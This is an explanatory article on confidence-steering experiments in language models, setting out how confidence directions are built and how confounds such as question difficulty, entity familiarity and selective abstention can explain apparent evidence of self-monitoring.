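# Confounds in Confidence-Steering Experiments: How First-Order Features Can Explain the Effect

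## What a confidence intervention is and what it is meant to show

A confidence intervention is an experiment in which researchers alter a language model's internal activity along a direction that tracks its confidence, then record whether the model abstains more or less often. A model abstains when it picks an option for not answering or replies "I don't know". Abstention is useful because a wrong answer to a medical question, for example, usually does more harm than a refusal. Researchers use the method to study metacognition, the assessment of one's own cognitive performance, which psychologists and neuroscientists have long investigated in people and animals.

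Some researchers take a successful intervention as evidence that the model monitors its own state and acts on what it finds. A more modest reading is that the intervention changed how the model represents the question or weighs its possible outputs, and that this change alone led it to abstain. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what the experimenter does to the model and which steps lead from the result to the conclusion.

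### Activations, probes and steering

Current language models are transformers. They break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

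A model's activations are the numbers in its residual stream at a given moment. Each position has thousands of them, so researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions, which are unit vectors along which some property seems to vary. Their two main tools are probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from the activations, without changing the model. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations at some layer while the model runs, and the later layers compute from the altered values.

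Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used multiple-choice questions. In one, the model is asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Options 1 to 4 are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, and option 5 is to abstain. The model must reply with a single number, so its decision depends on the probabilities of five tokens.

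In an example with invented figures, the model gives Sugeno a probability of 0.40, abstention 0.30, and the other three names 0.30 between them. It answers 2. The experimenter runs the same prompt again but subtracts a multiple of the confidence direction at a middle layer. Sugeno then gets 0.30 and abstention 0.42, and the model abstains. Because the prompt is the same in both runs, the subtraction must have caused the difference, but this result doesn't show what the subtraction did inside the model.

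### How researchers build a confidence direction

Researchers first need a measure of confidence, and two are in common use. Log-probability confidence is the probability of the chosen answer in the model's output distribution. Researchers usually calibrate it. Kumaran and colleagues, for instance, divided the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and used 1,000 separate questions to choose the constant that made confidence match accuracy as closely as possible. Verbal confidence is the rating the model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. In the same study, the prompt contained the question, the options and the model's earlier answer, and the model rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

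With a measure in hand, the researcher runs many questions, stores the activations at one layer and one token position, and sorts the trials by confidence. The direction comes from a subtraction:

v = (mean activation on high-confidence trials) − (mean activation on low-confidence trials)

Averaging cancels much of what varies between questions, such as subject matter, and leaves whatever differs on average between the two groups. Steering then adds αv to the activations r at the chosen layer, which pushes them towards the high-confidence group when α is positive and towards the low-confidence group when α is negative.

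The choice of trials matters a good deal. Kumaran and colleagues took activations at the last token of the prompt, with the abstain option on offer, and ranked trials by a margin:

m = (highest confidence among options 1 to 4) − (confidence in the abstain option)

They kept only trials on which the model chose a real option and got it right. They then selected 25 of the 75 trials with the largest margins and 25 of the 75 with the smallest, so that no option number accounted for more than 28% of the choices. Mean confidence was 0.64 in the large-margin group and 0.29 in the small-margin group. Before steering, they scaled the vector to 3% of the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and they varied α from 0.5 to 2 in either direction.

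These precautions do real work. Both groups consist entirely of correct answers, so the vector cannot simply encode the difference between being right and being wrong, and the balance of option numbers keeps it from encoding a preference for "3". But the subtraction preserves every other average difference between the groups. Suppose, as a simplification, that the activations on each trial are a sum of contributions: an amount c of confidence along a direction u, an amount d of question difficulty along a direction w, and noise. Then

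v = (difference in mean c) · u + (difference in mean d) · w + leftover noise

Questions that a model answers confidently tend to be easier. If so, the second term is not zero, and v is a mixture. The same is true for any other property that rises or falls with confidence. In the Gemma 3 experiment, confidence in abstaining is one such property by construction, because the margin includes the abstain option. Its mean was 0.12 in the high group and 0.27 in the low group. A vector built from that contrast may well contain a direct push for or against option 5. The name "confidence direction" describes how the researchers sorted their trials, which does not establish what the vector carries.

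### First-order and second-order confidence

Even a vector that carried only confidence would leave open how the system arrives at its confidence estimate, because it can do so in more than one way. The usual terms for these ways come from *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017), which models human decisions. In its standard case, a person judges whether a stimulus moves left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The person receives a noisy internal sample x, centred on the true value of d, and chooses "right" if x is above zero. Confidence is the probability that this choice matches d.

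On a first-order account, the sample that drove the choice also supplies the confidence. If both directions are equally likely beforehand and the noise has variance σ², Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|x|/σ²))

With σ = 1, a sample of 0.05 yields a confidence of about 0.52, and a sample of 1.5 yields about 0.95. Confidence here measures only the strength of the evidence. It can never drop below 0.5, because if the evidence had favoured the other answer, the person would have given that answer. A purely first-order system therefore cannot detect its own errors.

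On a second-order account the system evaluates its own decision. Fleming and Daw introduce the idea with two people, one who acts and one who rates the actor's performance. The actor has the sample x. The rater has a different sample y, which correlates with x to a degree ρ, and also sees which action a the actor took. To judge whether the action was right, the rater has to work out what state the actor was probably in:

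P(d | y, a) ∝ P(d | y) · P(a | y, d)

Fleming and Daw propose that one person can perform this same computation on their own actions. With noise of variance 1 in both samples, ρ = 0.5 and y = 1, which favours "right", confidence is about 0.93 if the person chose "right" and about 0.35 if they chose "left". In the second case, the system has detected a probable mistake. Fleming and Daw contrast this active inference about the decider with "a passive sensitivity to the difficulty of the decision". When ρ = 1 and the two samples are equally noisy, the samples are identical, so the second-order model reduces to the first-order one.

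The two accounts are hard to tell apart from behaviour. People's confidence rises with the strength of the stimulus when they are right and falls with it when they are wrong, and Fleming and Daw show that both accounts reproduce this pattern. Error detection rules out the simplest first-order model, but an intermediate "postdecisional" model, in which further evidence about the stimulus arrives after the choice, can also explain it. The second-order model's distinctive prediction is that a person's own action should inform their confidence rating. Some human data support this. In an anagram study that Fleming and Daw re-plot, people who decided first and rated their confidence afterwards distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones better than people who rated before deciding. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments with a similar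 gain, though the predicted drop in overall confidence appeared in only one of them.

The first-order and second-order accounts apply only approximately to language models. Log-probability confidence comes from the same distribution that selects the answer, so it is close to the first-order account. Verbal confidence looks more like the second-order account, at least in its outward structure, because the model is given its previous answer to assess. Kumaran and colleagues found that each measure helped predict abstention even when the statistical model already included the other. They consider this consistent with a second-order interpretation but acknowledge that other interpretations are possible.

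The distinction between first-order and second-order confidence also matters to higher-order theories of consciousness. On these theories, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reviews, a perception of a red apple is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that perceptual state. Second-order confidence might provide something like this self-representation, but first-order confidence does not. Which kind a model has is therefore relevant to assessing AI systems against indicators drawn from theories of consciousness, the method of *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). Even so, showing that a model has confidence falls well short of showing that it is conscious. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, doubt that confidence read from a network's output probabilities counts as a higher-order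 representation, because any network can compute it easily. Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, treats reports of awareness as second-order inferences about perception, and in the paper's simulations, confidence about which way a pattern tilts still varies when the model would report seeing nothing. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) argues against higher-order theories on the grounds that artificial networks produce confidence estimates without any plausible higher-order experience.

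### The argument, premise by premise

Researchers seldom write out the inference from a steering result to self-monitoring in full. It needs four premises:

1. The direction carries information about the model's confidence.
2. Moving the activations along the direction changes how often the model abstains.
3. The move changes nothing else that could explain the change in abstention.
4. The information that the direction carries is about the model itself.

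Therefore, the model uses a self-directed signal in deciding whether to answer.

A self-directed signal is a representation whose content or function concerns the model's own state, such as how likely its answer is to be right. A first-order feature, by contrast, represents the question, the world or the candidate answers.

A probe tests only premise 1. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations just before the answer. At the best layer, these explained 58% of the variance in log-probability confidence and 39% of the variance in verbal confidence. The same probes recovered almost nothing at the last token of the question, before the model had read the options. So the information is present, and it arises as the model processes the options. But the researchers trained the probe, and the model has no access to it. Activations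 contain a lot of information that a regression can recover but later layers ignore, so a probe can decode confidence well even if the model never uses it.

Steering shows a causal effect on behaviour, which probing does not, so it supports premise 2. The effect can be large. In Gemma 3, the abstention rate fell from 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. But steering alone does not show what the added vector represents in the layers that receive it, or that the model relies on the direction without intervention. Researchers test for that reliance with ablation, which removes the activations' component along the direction.

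A probe result and a steering result together do not show that a model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer. In the mixture described earlier, v contains one component that encodes confidence and another that raises or lowers the abstain option. The probe succeeds because of the first component, and steering succeeds because of the second. Premises 1 and 2 are then both true of v, even though the model does not use its confidence in the decision.

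Premise 3 is meant to exclude cases like that one. It is the claim that the intervention changed *nothing* else of consequence, so no single experiment can establish it in general, but researchers can name the likely alternatives and control for them one at a time.

Premise 4 is a claim about what the steered direction represents, and it can be false even when the intervention is perfectly clean. For example, a direction might encode only how obscure a question is, and steering along it might alter abstention only by changing the model's estimate of obscurity. The model would then be using a fact about the question that an observer could know without knowing anything about the model. *Searching for phenomenal consciousness in LLMs*, a research report on tests for higher-order monitoring, raises the corresponding worry about calibration. Language models often state confidence levels that match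 their accuracy fairly well, but they might do so entirely by "extrospection", meaning inference from outward facts, with no access to their own internal states.

There is also some doubt about what "confidence" refers to in premise 1. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran scored verbal confidence, given on a ten-step scale, and log-probability confidence by how well each separated committed from abstained answers and correct from incorrect ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen committed (or correct) answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen abstained (or incorrect) one, so 0.5 is chance. Across eight combinations of model and test, verbal confidence predicted the later decision better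 than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13. For log-probability confidence, the median difference was 0.02.

Kumaran points out that this gap is not conclusive, because a model that abstained whenever a noisy estimate of correctness fell below some threshold would also produce a gap. The more informative analysis removed the part of verbal confidence that overlapped with log-probability confidence. The remainder still predicted the decision to commit, but its relation to correctness fell to near chance. A direction derived from verbal confidence may therefore represent readiness to stand by an answer more than an estimate of being right. That readiness is arguably a state of the model, but the argument for self-monitoring is about the model's judgement of its own accuracy.

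### Four rival explanations

Four rival explanations account for the steering effect without a self-directed signal. Each implies that premise 3 or premise 4 is false, and some can be framed as objections to either premise.

The first explanation is that the direction may encode how hard the question is for anyone, since high-confidence trials are easier on average. In that case, premise 4 fails. The push may instead change how well the model can do the task. A model that has become worse at telling Sugeno from Tanaka might abstain more because the evidence for each name has weakened, and premise 3 would then fail.

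Familiarity is a narrower property than difficulty. The name of a person or a prize may appear often in a model's training text or hardly ever, and the model's activations may reflect the difference. A question about a famous name can still be hard, and one about an obscure name can be easy if the other options are absurd. If the direction encodes familiarity, steering raises or lowers the apparent familiarity of the entity in the question in later layers, and the model answers or abstains accordingly. The direction would then seem to represent something about the entity. It is disputed whether a system that estimates its own reliability from such cues is monitoring itself, and the answer depends on how the model uses the cue.

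A third explanation is that the push may act directly on the output distribution, either by making it sharper or flatter over the five tokens or by simply raising the probability of the token "5". In the invented example above, abstention overtook Sugeno after a shift of 0.12, and a direct push on that token would produce the shift without any judgement about the answer. This casts doubt on premise 3. It also casts doubt on premise 4 if the direction encodes only the strength of evidence for each option, since that is confidence in the first-order sense.

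The last rival explanation is that adding a vector to the residual stream can produce an off-distribution activation, an internal state that no ordinary input would produce. The later layers still process this state, and abstention may even rise or fall in an orderly way as a result. But training never shaped how those layers respond to such a state, so their response is poor evidence of how the model decides without steering. Kumaran and colleagues kept the added vector small, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because even a small vector can move activations into a state they never otherwise reach.

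## Task difficulty and the matching of accuracy

Task difficulty could explain a steering result in two ways, and each needs its own control. If the direction only represents how hard the question is, researchers should be able to predict much of the signal from the question alone. If steering made the model worse at the task, the model will get fewer questions right when it has to answer all of them.

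### Three quantities that rise and fall together

General difficulty is how often people, or models as a group, get a question wrong. Model-specific difficulty is how often a particular model gets it wrong over many attempts. A self-estimate is that model's own assessment, on a single trial, of whether the answer it is giving is right, and it is the only one of the three that is a self-directed signal.

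Suppose one in five language models can answer a question about an obscure chess tournament, but a model trained on a lot of chess text gets it right in 45 of 50 attempts. On one attempt the options appear in an unlucky order, and the model assigns its choice a probability of only 0.4. General difficulty is high, model-specific difficulty is low, and the self-estimate on that attempt is low. Over a whole test, such disagreements are uncommon and the three quantities correlate, so a direction built from any one of them will partly track the other two.

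Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared general and model-specific difficulty on about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition. They measured general difficulty with scores based on students' results, and model-specific difficulty by each model's share of correct answers over repeated attempts, with 50 attempts per problem for the smaller models and 5 for the larger one. They then trained linear probes on the activations just before the model began to write. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the student-based difficulty scores, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Five attempts give a coarse estimate of the success rate, which may account for part of the gap in the larger model, but the gap was still about 0.2 with 50 attempts.

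So the students' difficulty is easier to read from a model's activations than the model's own success rate. Much of the information about the students' difficulty is in the wording. A linear model that saw only weighted word counts reached 0.72 to 0.74 for the students' difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate.

The model-specific signal is still distinct from general difficulty. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning length, the probe's predictions of success correlated with the students' scores at about 0.65 when the model reasoned briefly and about 0.45 when it reasoned at length. At every setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did.

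Comparing only trials that the model got right does not equalise difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports that, even among problems a given model had solved, unstable answers, uncertainty about meaning and longer solutions went with problems that other models tended to fail. Although Kumaran and colleagues used only correct answers to build the Gemma 3 vector, their low-confidence group may still have contained harder questions. They included a difficulty score as a covariate when they modelled unsteered abstention, but this does not change which questions went into the vector.

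### What the question alone gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, asked how well one can predict a model's mistakes without looking at the model. In hallucination prediction, researchers train a classifier on a model's activations to forecast, before the model answers, whether the answer will be right. Earlier work reported high scores on this task and equated them with self-awareness. Seo and colleagues object that activations carry both model-side information, which concerns the particular model (for example, whether it has stored the relevant fact), and question-side information, which is available to anyone who reads the question.

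A question's topic is one source of question-side information. If a model answers most science questions correctly and most history questions incorrectly, a classifier that only detects history questions will predict the model's errors well. The classifier will also predict failure on a question about Abraham Lincoln, even if the model answers it correctly.

The format of a question can also predict whether a model will answer it correctly. In one test, LLaMA-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered 73% of the yes/no questions correctly and 40% of the numerical ones. Faulty answer keys can create similar patterns. ParaRel, a collection of factual prompts, accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can learn that answers about people's fields of work are often marked wrong without detecting anything about what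 the model knows.

Finding and removing every such shortcut by hand would be hopeless, so Seo and colleagues estimated their total effect. They encoded each question with sBERT, a 22.7-million-parameter model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained a small classifier on those numbers to predict whether LLaMA would answer correctly. The encoder has no information about LLaMA. The classifier is trained on LLaMA's record of right and wrong answers, but its only input at test time is the encoded question.

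The scores below are AUROC values in per cent. AUROC is the probability that a question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong, so random guessing gives 50. In the "separate topics" rows, the training and test questions come from different subject areas.

| Model and ParaRel version | Question only | Probe of the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B, shared topics | 82.6 | 88.8 | 6.2 |
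| LLaMA 8B, separate topics | 57.6 | 70.3 | 12.8 |
| LLaMA 70B, shared topics | 87.0 | 89.9 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA 70B, separate topics | 53.3 | 68.7 | 15.4 |

When questions share topics, a classifier given only the question does nearly as well as one with access to the model. ParaRel is an extreme case, but the question-only classifier still scored between 67 and 70 on five other test sets, so a probe score of 80 on such a test is much less impressive than it looks.

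The last column contains Seo and colleagues' estimate of the model-side contribution:

model-side contribution ≈ (score of the probe) − (score of the question-only classifier)

Two of the three assumptions behind this subtraction concern sBERT. The first is that sBERT extracts the same question-side information as the far larger LLaMA. If LLaMA extracts more, some of that information survives the subtraction and is counted as self-awareness. The second is that sBERT encodes almost no knowledge of the world, so that what it does encode is independent of LLaMA's knowledge. If sBERT's encoding reflects which names are common in text, and LLaMA encodes more facts about common names, the subtraction removes too much.

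The remaining assumption, that the two contributions add up, is the most doubtful. AUROC has a ceiling of 100, so a question-only score of 83 leaves at most 17 points for anything else. If the two kinds of information are instead independent, normally distributed signals that the probe combines optimally, then the squares of the corresponding z-scores add, rather than the scores themselves. Model-side information alone would then score about 78 with shared topics and about 69 with separate topics. Seo and colleagues infer from the rise in the difference, from 6.2 to 12.8, that probes use more model-side information once the shortcuts are gone, but this alternative calculation implies that they use less. Their basic finding, that question-side information accounts for much of the probe's success, holds under either calculation, but the size of the remainder depends heavily on which one is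 used.

The experiment with separate topics is also ambiguous. A probe can fail on new topics because it relied on topic as a shortcut, or because the model encodes its own knowledge somewhat differently in each area, which is not a shortcut.

Even a perfect subtraction would isolate model-specific information, which includes more than self-directed signals. If LLaMA has stored a fact firmly, its activations may contain a strong representation of the answer, and a probe can learn that strong representations go with correct answers. This information is model-specific, but the representation is about physics or Bernoulli, not LLaMA.

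Seo and colleagues also told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its leading candidates for the first token. This single number scored 73.1 with separate topics, above the probe's 70.3, though it scored only 69.2 with shared topics. They suggest that one number has too little room to encode a question's topic. However, researchers who sort trials by output confidence then build the steering vector by averaging activations with thousands of dimensions, and this step reintroduces topic and format.

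The question-only classifier could help there too, though Seo and colleagues did no steering. A researcher could train it to predict the model's confidence, then pair each high-confidence trial with a low-confidence trial that has the same predicted confidence. A vector built from these pairs should contain little of the difficulty that a small encoder can detect, but it could still contain difficulty that the encoder misses.

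### Steering along a difficulty direction

If models represent difficulty along a direction, steering along it might change their behavior, and a confidence vector that overlaps with it would have the same effect. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) looked for such directions in 60 models. Their best probes predicted human difficulty scores with a rank correlation of 0.88 for competition mathematics and 0.81 for competitive programming. The best correlation was 0.58 for a set of school mathematics problems whose difficulty was scored by how language models performed on them.

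They then steered one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 500 mathematics problems. Steering it towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of difficulty, most of all at the largest strength they tried. Steering it towards "hard" lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except at the smallest strength, which raised accuracy on the hard ones. A side effect like this would undermine a confidence experiment.

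It isn't clear, though, that steering changed how hard the problems were for the model. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, while the model steered towards "easy" wrote a short solution with Python code and got the right answer. Across the test, steering towards "easy" produced shorter outputs and more code. Accuracy may have improved because the model stopped rambling. Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison with random directions, so steering equally strongly in an arbitrary direction might have stopped the repetition too. They also acknowledge that the effect may be specific to this model.

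Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied the path that a model's activations take while it reasons. They measured the path's directness as the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the distance travelled. They found that, after controlling for text length, harder problems had more direct paths, and that a linear probe could read difficulty from the activations. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they steered along the probe's direction at nine strengths, from three standard deviations below to three above, and did the same with a random direction and one orthogonal to the probe's. All three directions gave statistically indistinguishable results. Reasoning length stayed within 5% throughout, and the link between difficulty and directness showed no consistent trend as steering strength changed.

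Gjølbye and colleagues also deleted the difficulty information from the recorded activations, and the link changed only from 0.4829 to 0.4828 on programming problems. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because they deleted the information after the run, when the model could already have used it. A few directions also contribute very little to the shape of a path through thousands of dimensions.

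The two steering results are compatible because the experiments used different models and measured different outcomes. Gjølbye and colleagues measured path shape and length, Lugoloobi and Russell measured accuracy, and neither experiment had an abstain option. Together, the results show that steering along a readable difficulty direction may or may not have an effect. An overlap between a confidence vector and a difficulty direction is a reason to suspect that steering changed the model's ability, but showing that it did requires a behavioural measurement.

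### Matching accuracy, in people and in models

Studies of human confidence face a similar problem. People are less confident when they find a task harder, so a difference in confidence between two groups may reflect only a difference in performance. Researchers usually adjust the task until the groups perform equally well, then compare their confidence.

A common tool is the two-down, one-up staircase, which makes the task harder after two correct responses in a row and easier after one mistake. If p is the chance of a correct response, the chance of two in a row is p². The staircase settles where a step in either direction is equally likely, at p² = 0.5, or an accuracy of about 71%.

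Seow, Fleming and Hauser (2025), in *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, used this method with 327 people. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, or which of two animals they had just seen, and rated their confidence after each choice. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident, and people with more compulsive symptoms were more confident. Because the staircase kept everyone near the same accuracy, Seow and colleagues could treat these differences as biases in confidence. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, adjusted the brightness of stimuli for each person to make a perception task about as hard as a memory task, then compared brain activity during confidence ratings in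 both.

The closest human analogue to a steering experiment compares the same people with and without an intervention. Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020), in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, had 23 people judge which of two moving patterns had been on screen longer. In half of the trials, participants also tracked the patterns by pressing keys. A separate staircase for each condition kept accuracy nearly equal, at 72.0% with tracking and 72.1% without. Confidence was slightly higher with tracking, and better performance cannot explain the increase. The staircases could have equalized accuracy by presenting easier stimuli in one condition. Filevich and colleagues checked for this and found no clear difference in stimulus difficulty, although the statistical evidence was inconclusive.

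A small model shows what matching can do for a steering experiment. Each question has one right and one wrong answer, and the system receives evidence x, which is positive when it favours the right one. The system answers according to the sign of x and abstains when the size of x is below a threshold t. If x is normally distributed with mean μ and a standard deviation of 1, then

forced-answer accuracy = Φ(μ)

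abstention rate = Φ(t − μ) − Φ(−t − μ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With μ = 1 and t = 0.5, the system abstains on 24% of questions and would get 84% right if it had to answer them all.

Suppose an intervention raises abstention to 34%. It might have halved the mean of the evidence, as a harder task would, and forced-answer accuracy would then fall to 69%. Or it might have raised the threshold to 0.71, which would leave forced-answer accuracy at 84% and make the system more cautious but no less able. If the system calculates its confidence by the first-order formula from Fleming and Daw, it would now need a confidence of 0.81 to answer, up from 0.73. We can distinguish the two cases by forced-answer accuracy, but not by abstention rate.

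This test cannot distinguish a change in the rule for abstaining from a change in only the strength of the evidence about the question. If the threshold stays at 0.5 and every x is multiplied by about 0.7, the scaled evidence falls between −0.5 and 0.5 exactly when the original evidence fell between −0.71 and 0.71. The system therefore abstains on the same questions as it would with the higher threshold. Its forced answers are also the same, because the scaling never changes the sign of x. Even a question-by-question record of answers and abstentions could not distinguish the two interventions.

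A higher threshold would not amount to self-monitoring either. The system in the example compares the strength of its evidence with a constant, which a purely first-order system can do. Matching accuracy also cannot detect a change in how difficult the model represents a question to be if its ability to answer is unaffected. If steering makes a question look harder without changing the evidence for each answer, abstention rises but forced-answer accuracy stays the same. Matching therefore rules out a loss of ability, but the question-side comparison is still needed to rule out an effect of represented difficulty.

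A failure to match accuracy does not rule out self-monitoring. A system that tracked its own reliability should abstain more often after an intervention that made it less reliable. When forced-answer accuracy falls, the experiment therefore cannot distinguish self-monitoring from first-order explanations.

Matching is easier with language models in one respect, because a researcher can run the same question twice under the same push, once with the abstain option and once without, and doesn't need a staircase. The researcher looks for strengths at which forced-answer accuracy stays the same and checks whether abstention still changes. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the abstain option in the prompt and take the most probable real answer as the forced answer. The two methods can give different answers. In Kumaran and colleagues' work with GPT-4o, the model's answer without an abstain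 option was still its most probable real answer in 82% of trials after they added the option and a warning to be careful.

Experiments cannot be expected to match accuracy exactly. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error on one accuracy figure is about four percentage points, so two figures could appear to match despite a small loss. In the example above, a fall in forced-answer accuracy from 84% to 79% raises abstention from 24% to only 29% if the threshold stays the same. A loss of that size could explain a small steering effect but not a large one.

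*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) applies a looser version of the method to a different behaviour, changing an answer because of a cue in the prompt. It accepts only steering strengths that keep accuracy without the cue at 0.85 or above and move confidence by at least 0.03. In Gemma-2-9b-it, steering moved confidence by up to 0.41, but the rate at which the model changed its answer because of the cue moved by at most 0.03. An accuracy floor is a weaker control than matching accuracy, since accuracy could drop from 0.95 to 0.85 and still pass, but this hardly matters here because the behaviour did not change much. A large change in measured confidence therefore need not affect a decision that one might expect to depend on it.

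Another design fixes the answers before steering. In Kumaran's two-stage experiment, the model has already answered when it decides whether to commit or abstain, so steering that decision cannot change the answer. Recorded accuracy is therefore identical with and without steering, which is better than an approximate match. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence shifted the decision. Verbal confidence was also still associated with the unsteered decision after controlling for correctness and question difficulty. But the model sees its answer again when it decides, and steering at that point could make the answer harder to evaluate. Asking the steered model to answer afresh would show whether its ability had changed.

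Researchers who cannot match accuracy sometimes correct for it statistically. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would have produced the observed confidence ratings if the person had used the evidence ideally. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is meant to measure the quality of confidence judgements at a given level of performance, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a prominent measure in human research. The ratio controls for accuracy less reliably than matching does. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the framework where it applies but notes recent challenges to the ratio's independence from performance. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) drops the ratio for open-ended questions, which involve no choice between two alternatives. Forcing such questions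 into a two-choice format holds the ratio near 1 by construction.

### Accuracy among answered questions

Accuracy on the questions a steered model answered is the wrong measure of its ability, because steering changes which questions it answers. The last row of the table adds an intervention that both lowers the mean of the evidence and raises the threshold.

| Mean of evidence | Threshold | Abstention | Forced-answer accuracy | Accuracy among answered |
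|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 24% | 84% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 34% | 69% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 34% | 84% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 50% | 79% | 91% |

Raising the threshold alone increases accuracy among answered questions from 91% to 93%, because the system drops some of its weaker answers without any improvement in its ability. In the last row, accuracy among answered questions is the same as at the start, but forced-answer accuracy has fallen by five points. A researcher who relied on the first measure would wrongly conclude that the intervention had not affected ability.

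The same selection occurs without steering. GPT-4o got 63.7% of Kumaran and colleagues' questions right when it had to answer. Given the option to abstain, it answered 43.4% of them and got 69.1% of those right. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) lists forced accuracy next to accuracy on the answered items, which avoids confusing the two. It also reports that models often abstained on moral reasoning questions despite being more accurate there than on science and mathematics, so abstention does not simply rise with difficulty across kinds of task.

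Selection can distort a steering result quite badly, as Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found in research on social stereotypes. They used BBQ, a test in which a model chooses between two people or answers "unknown". In its ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, the published bias score is

bias score = (share of questions answered) × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

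A model can lower its bias score just by answering fewer questions. Li and colleagues removed a stereotype direction from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, and the score fell in all 11 question categories. In the age category, the share of ambiguous questions that the model answered fell from 98% to 65%. When the context settled the answer, stereotyped preference among the answered questions fell in only 8 of the 11 categories, and it rose slightly in the age category. In a separate check of 1,500 questions whose context settled the answer, the model wrongly switched to "unknown" on 20.8%.

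The measure of preference among answered questions has its own selection problem, so Li and colleagues reweighted it. They grouped questions by template and gave each template the weight it had among the questions answered before steering. This removed more than half of the apparent worsening, but reweighting cannot correct for changes in which questions the model answers within a template. The pattern was different in Llama-3.2-3B, where the same kind of intervention barely changed the answer rate and preference among answered questions fell in all six categories they tested. Researchers therefore have to measure in each model whether steering acts through abstention.

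Kumaran and colleagues report that Gemma 3 answered 33.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence, with 59.2% of those answers correct, and 93% at the strongest push towards high confidence, with 53.7% correct. These accuracies describe very different sets of questions, but they do put limits on forced-answer accuracy. At the high-confidence end, the model answered 50% of all questions correctly and abstained on 7%, so its forced-answer accuracy must lie between 50% and 57%. In Kumaran's later experiment, four unsteered models, including Gemma 3, had accuracies between 54% and 65% on multiple-choice questions from the same source. If the two sets of questions are comparable, steering towards high confidence can have raised Gemma 3's accuracy by about three points at most, which is far too little to explain why it almost stopped abstaining. At the low-confidence end, the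 model answered only 20% of all questions correctly and abstained on 66.5%, so its forced-answer accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 86%, a range consistent with either a severe loss of ability or no loss.

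## Familiarity with the entity asked about

Matching questions on accuracy does not remove familiarity from a confidence direction, because two questions can be equally hard for a model even if one names a familiar entity and the other an unfamiliar one.

A model's activations can reflect familiarity with a person before the model has formed any answer. As the model processes a name, its early layers combine information from the name's tokens at the position of the last token. Later layers can retrieve facts about the person from that position if the training text contained many, but there is little to retrieve if it contained none. The activations there may already differ between familiar and unfamiliar names.

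### Known and unknown latents

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this difference in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight Google models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary of many thousands. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction in the residual stream and an activation value that is zero at most tokens.

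They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete statements about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the entities in between. For each latent, they then calculated

separation score = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

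and the reverse for unknown entities. They ranked latents by their lowest score across the four entity types, so a latent that recognised only athletes would rank low. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

In the 2-billion-parameter model (2B), the top unknown latent is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the top known latent is active on the correct names, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Of the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown latent was active on 53% and the known latent on 6%.

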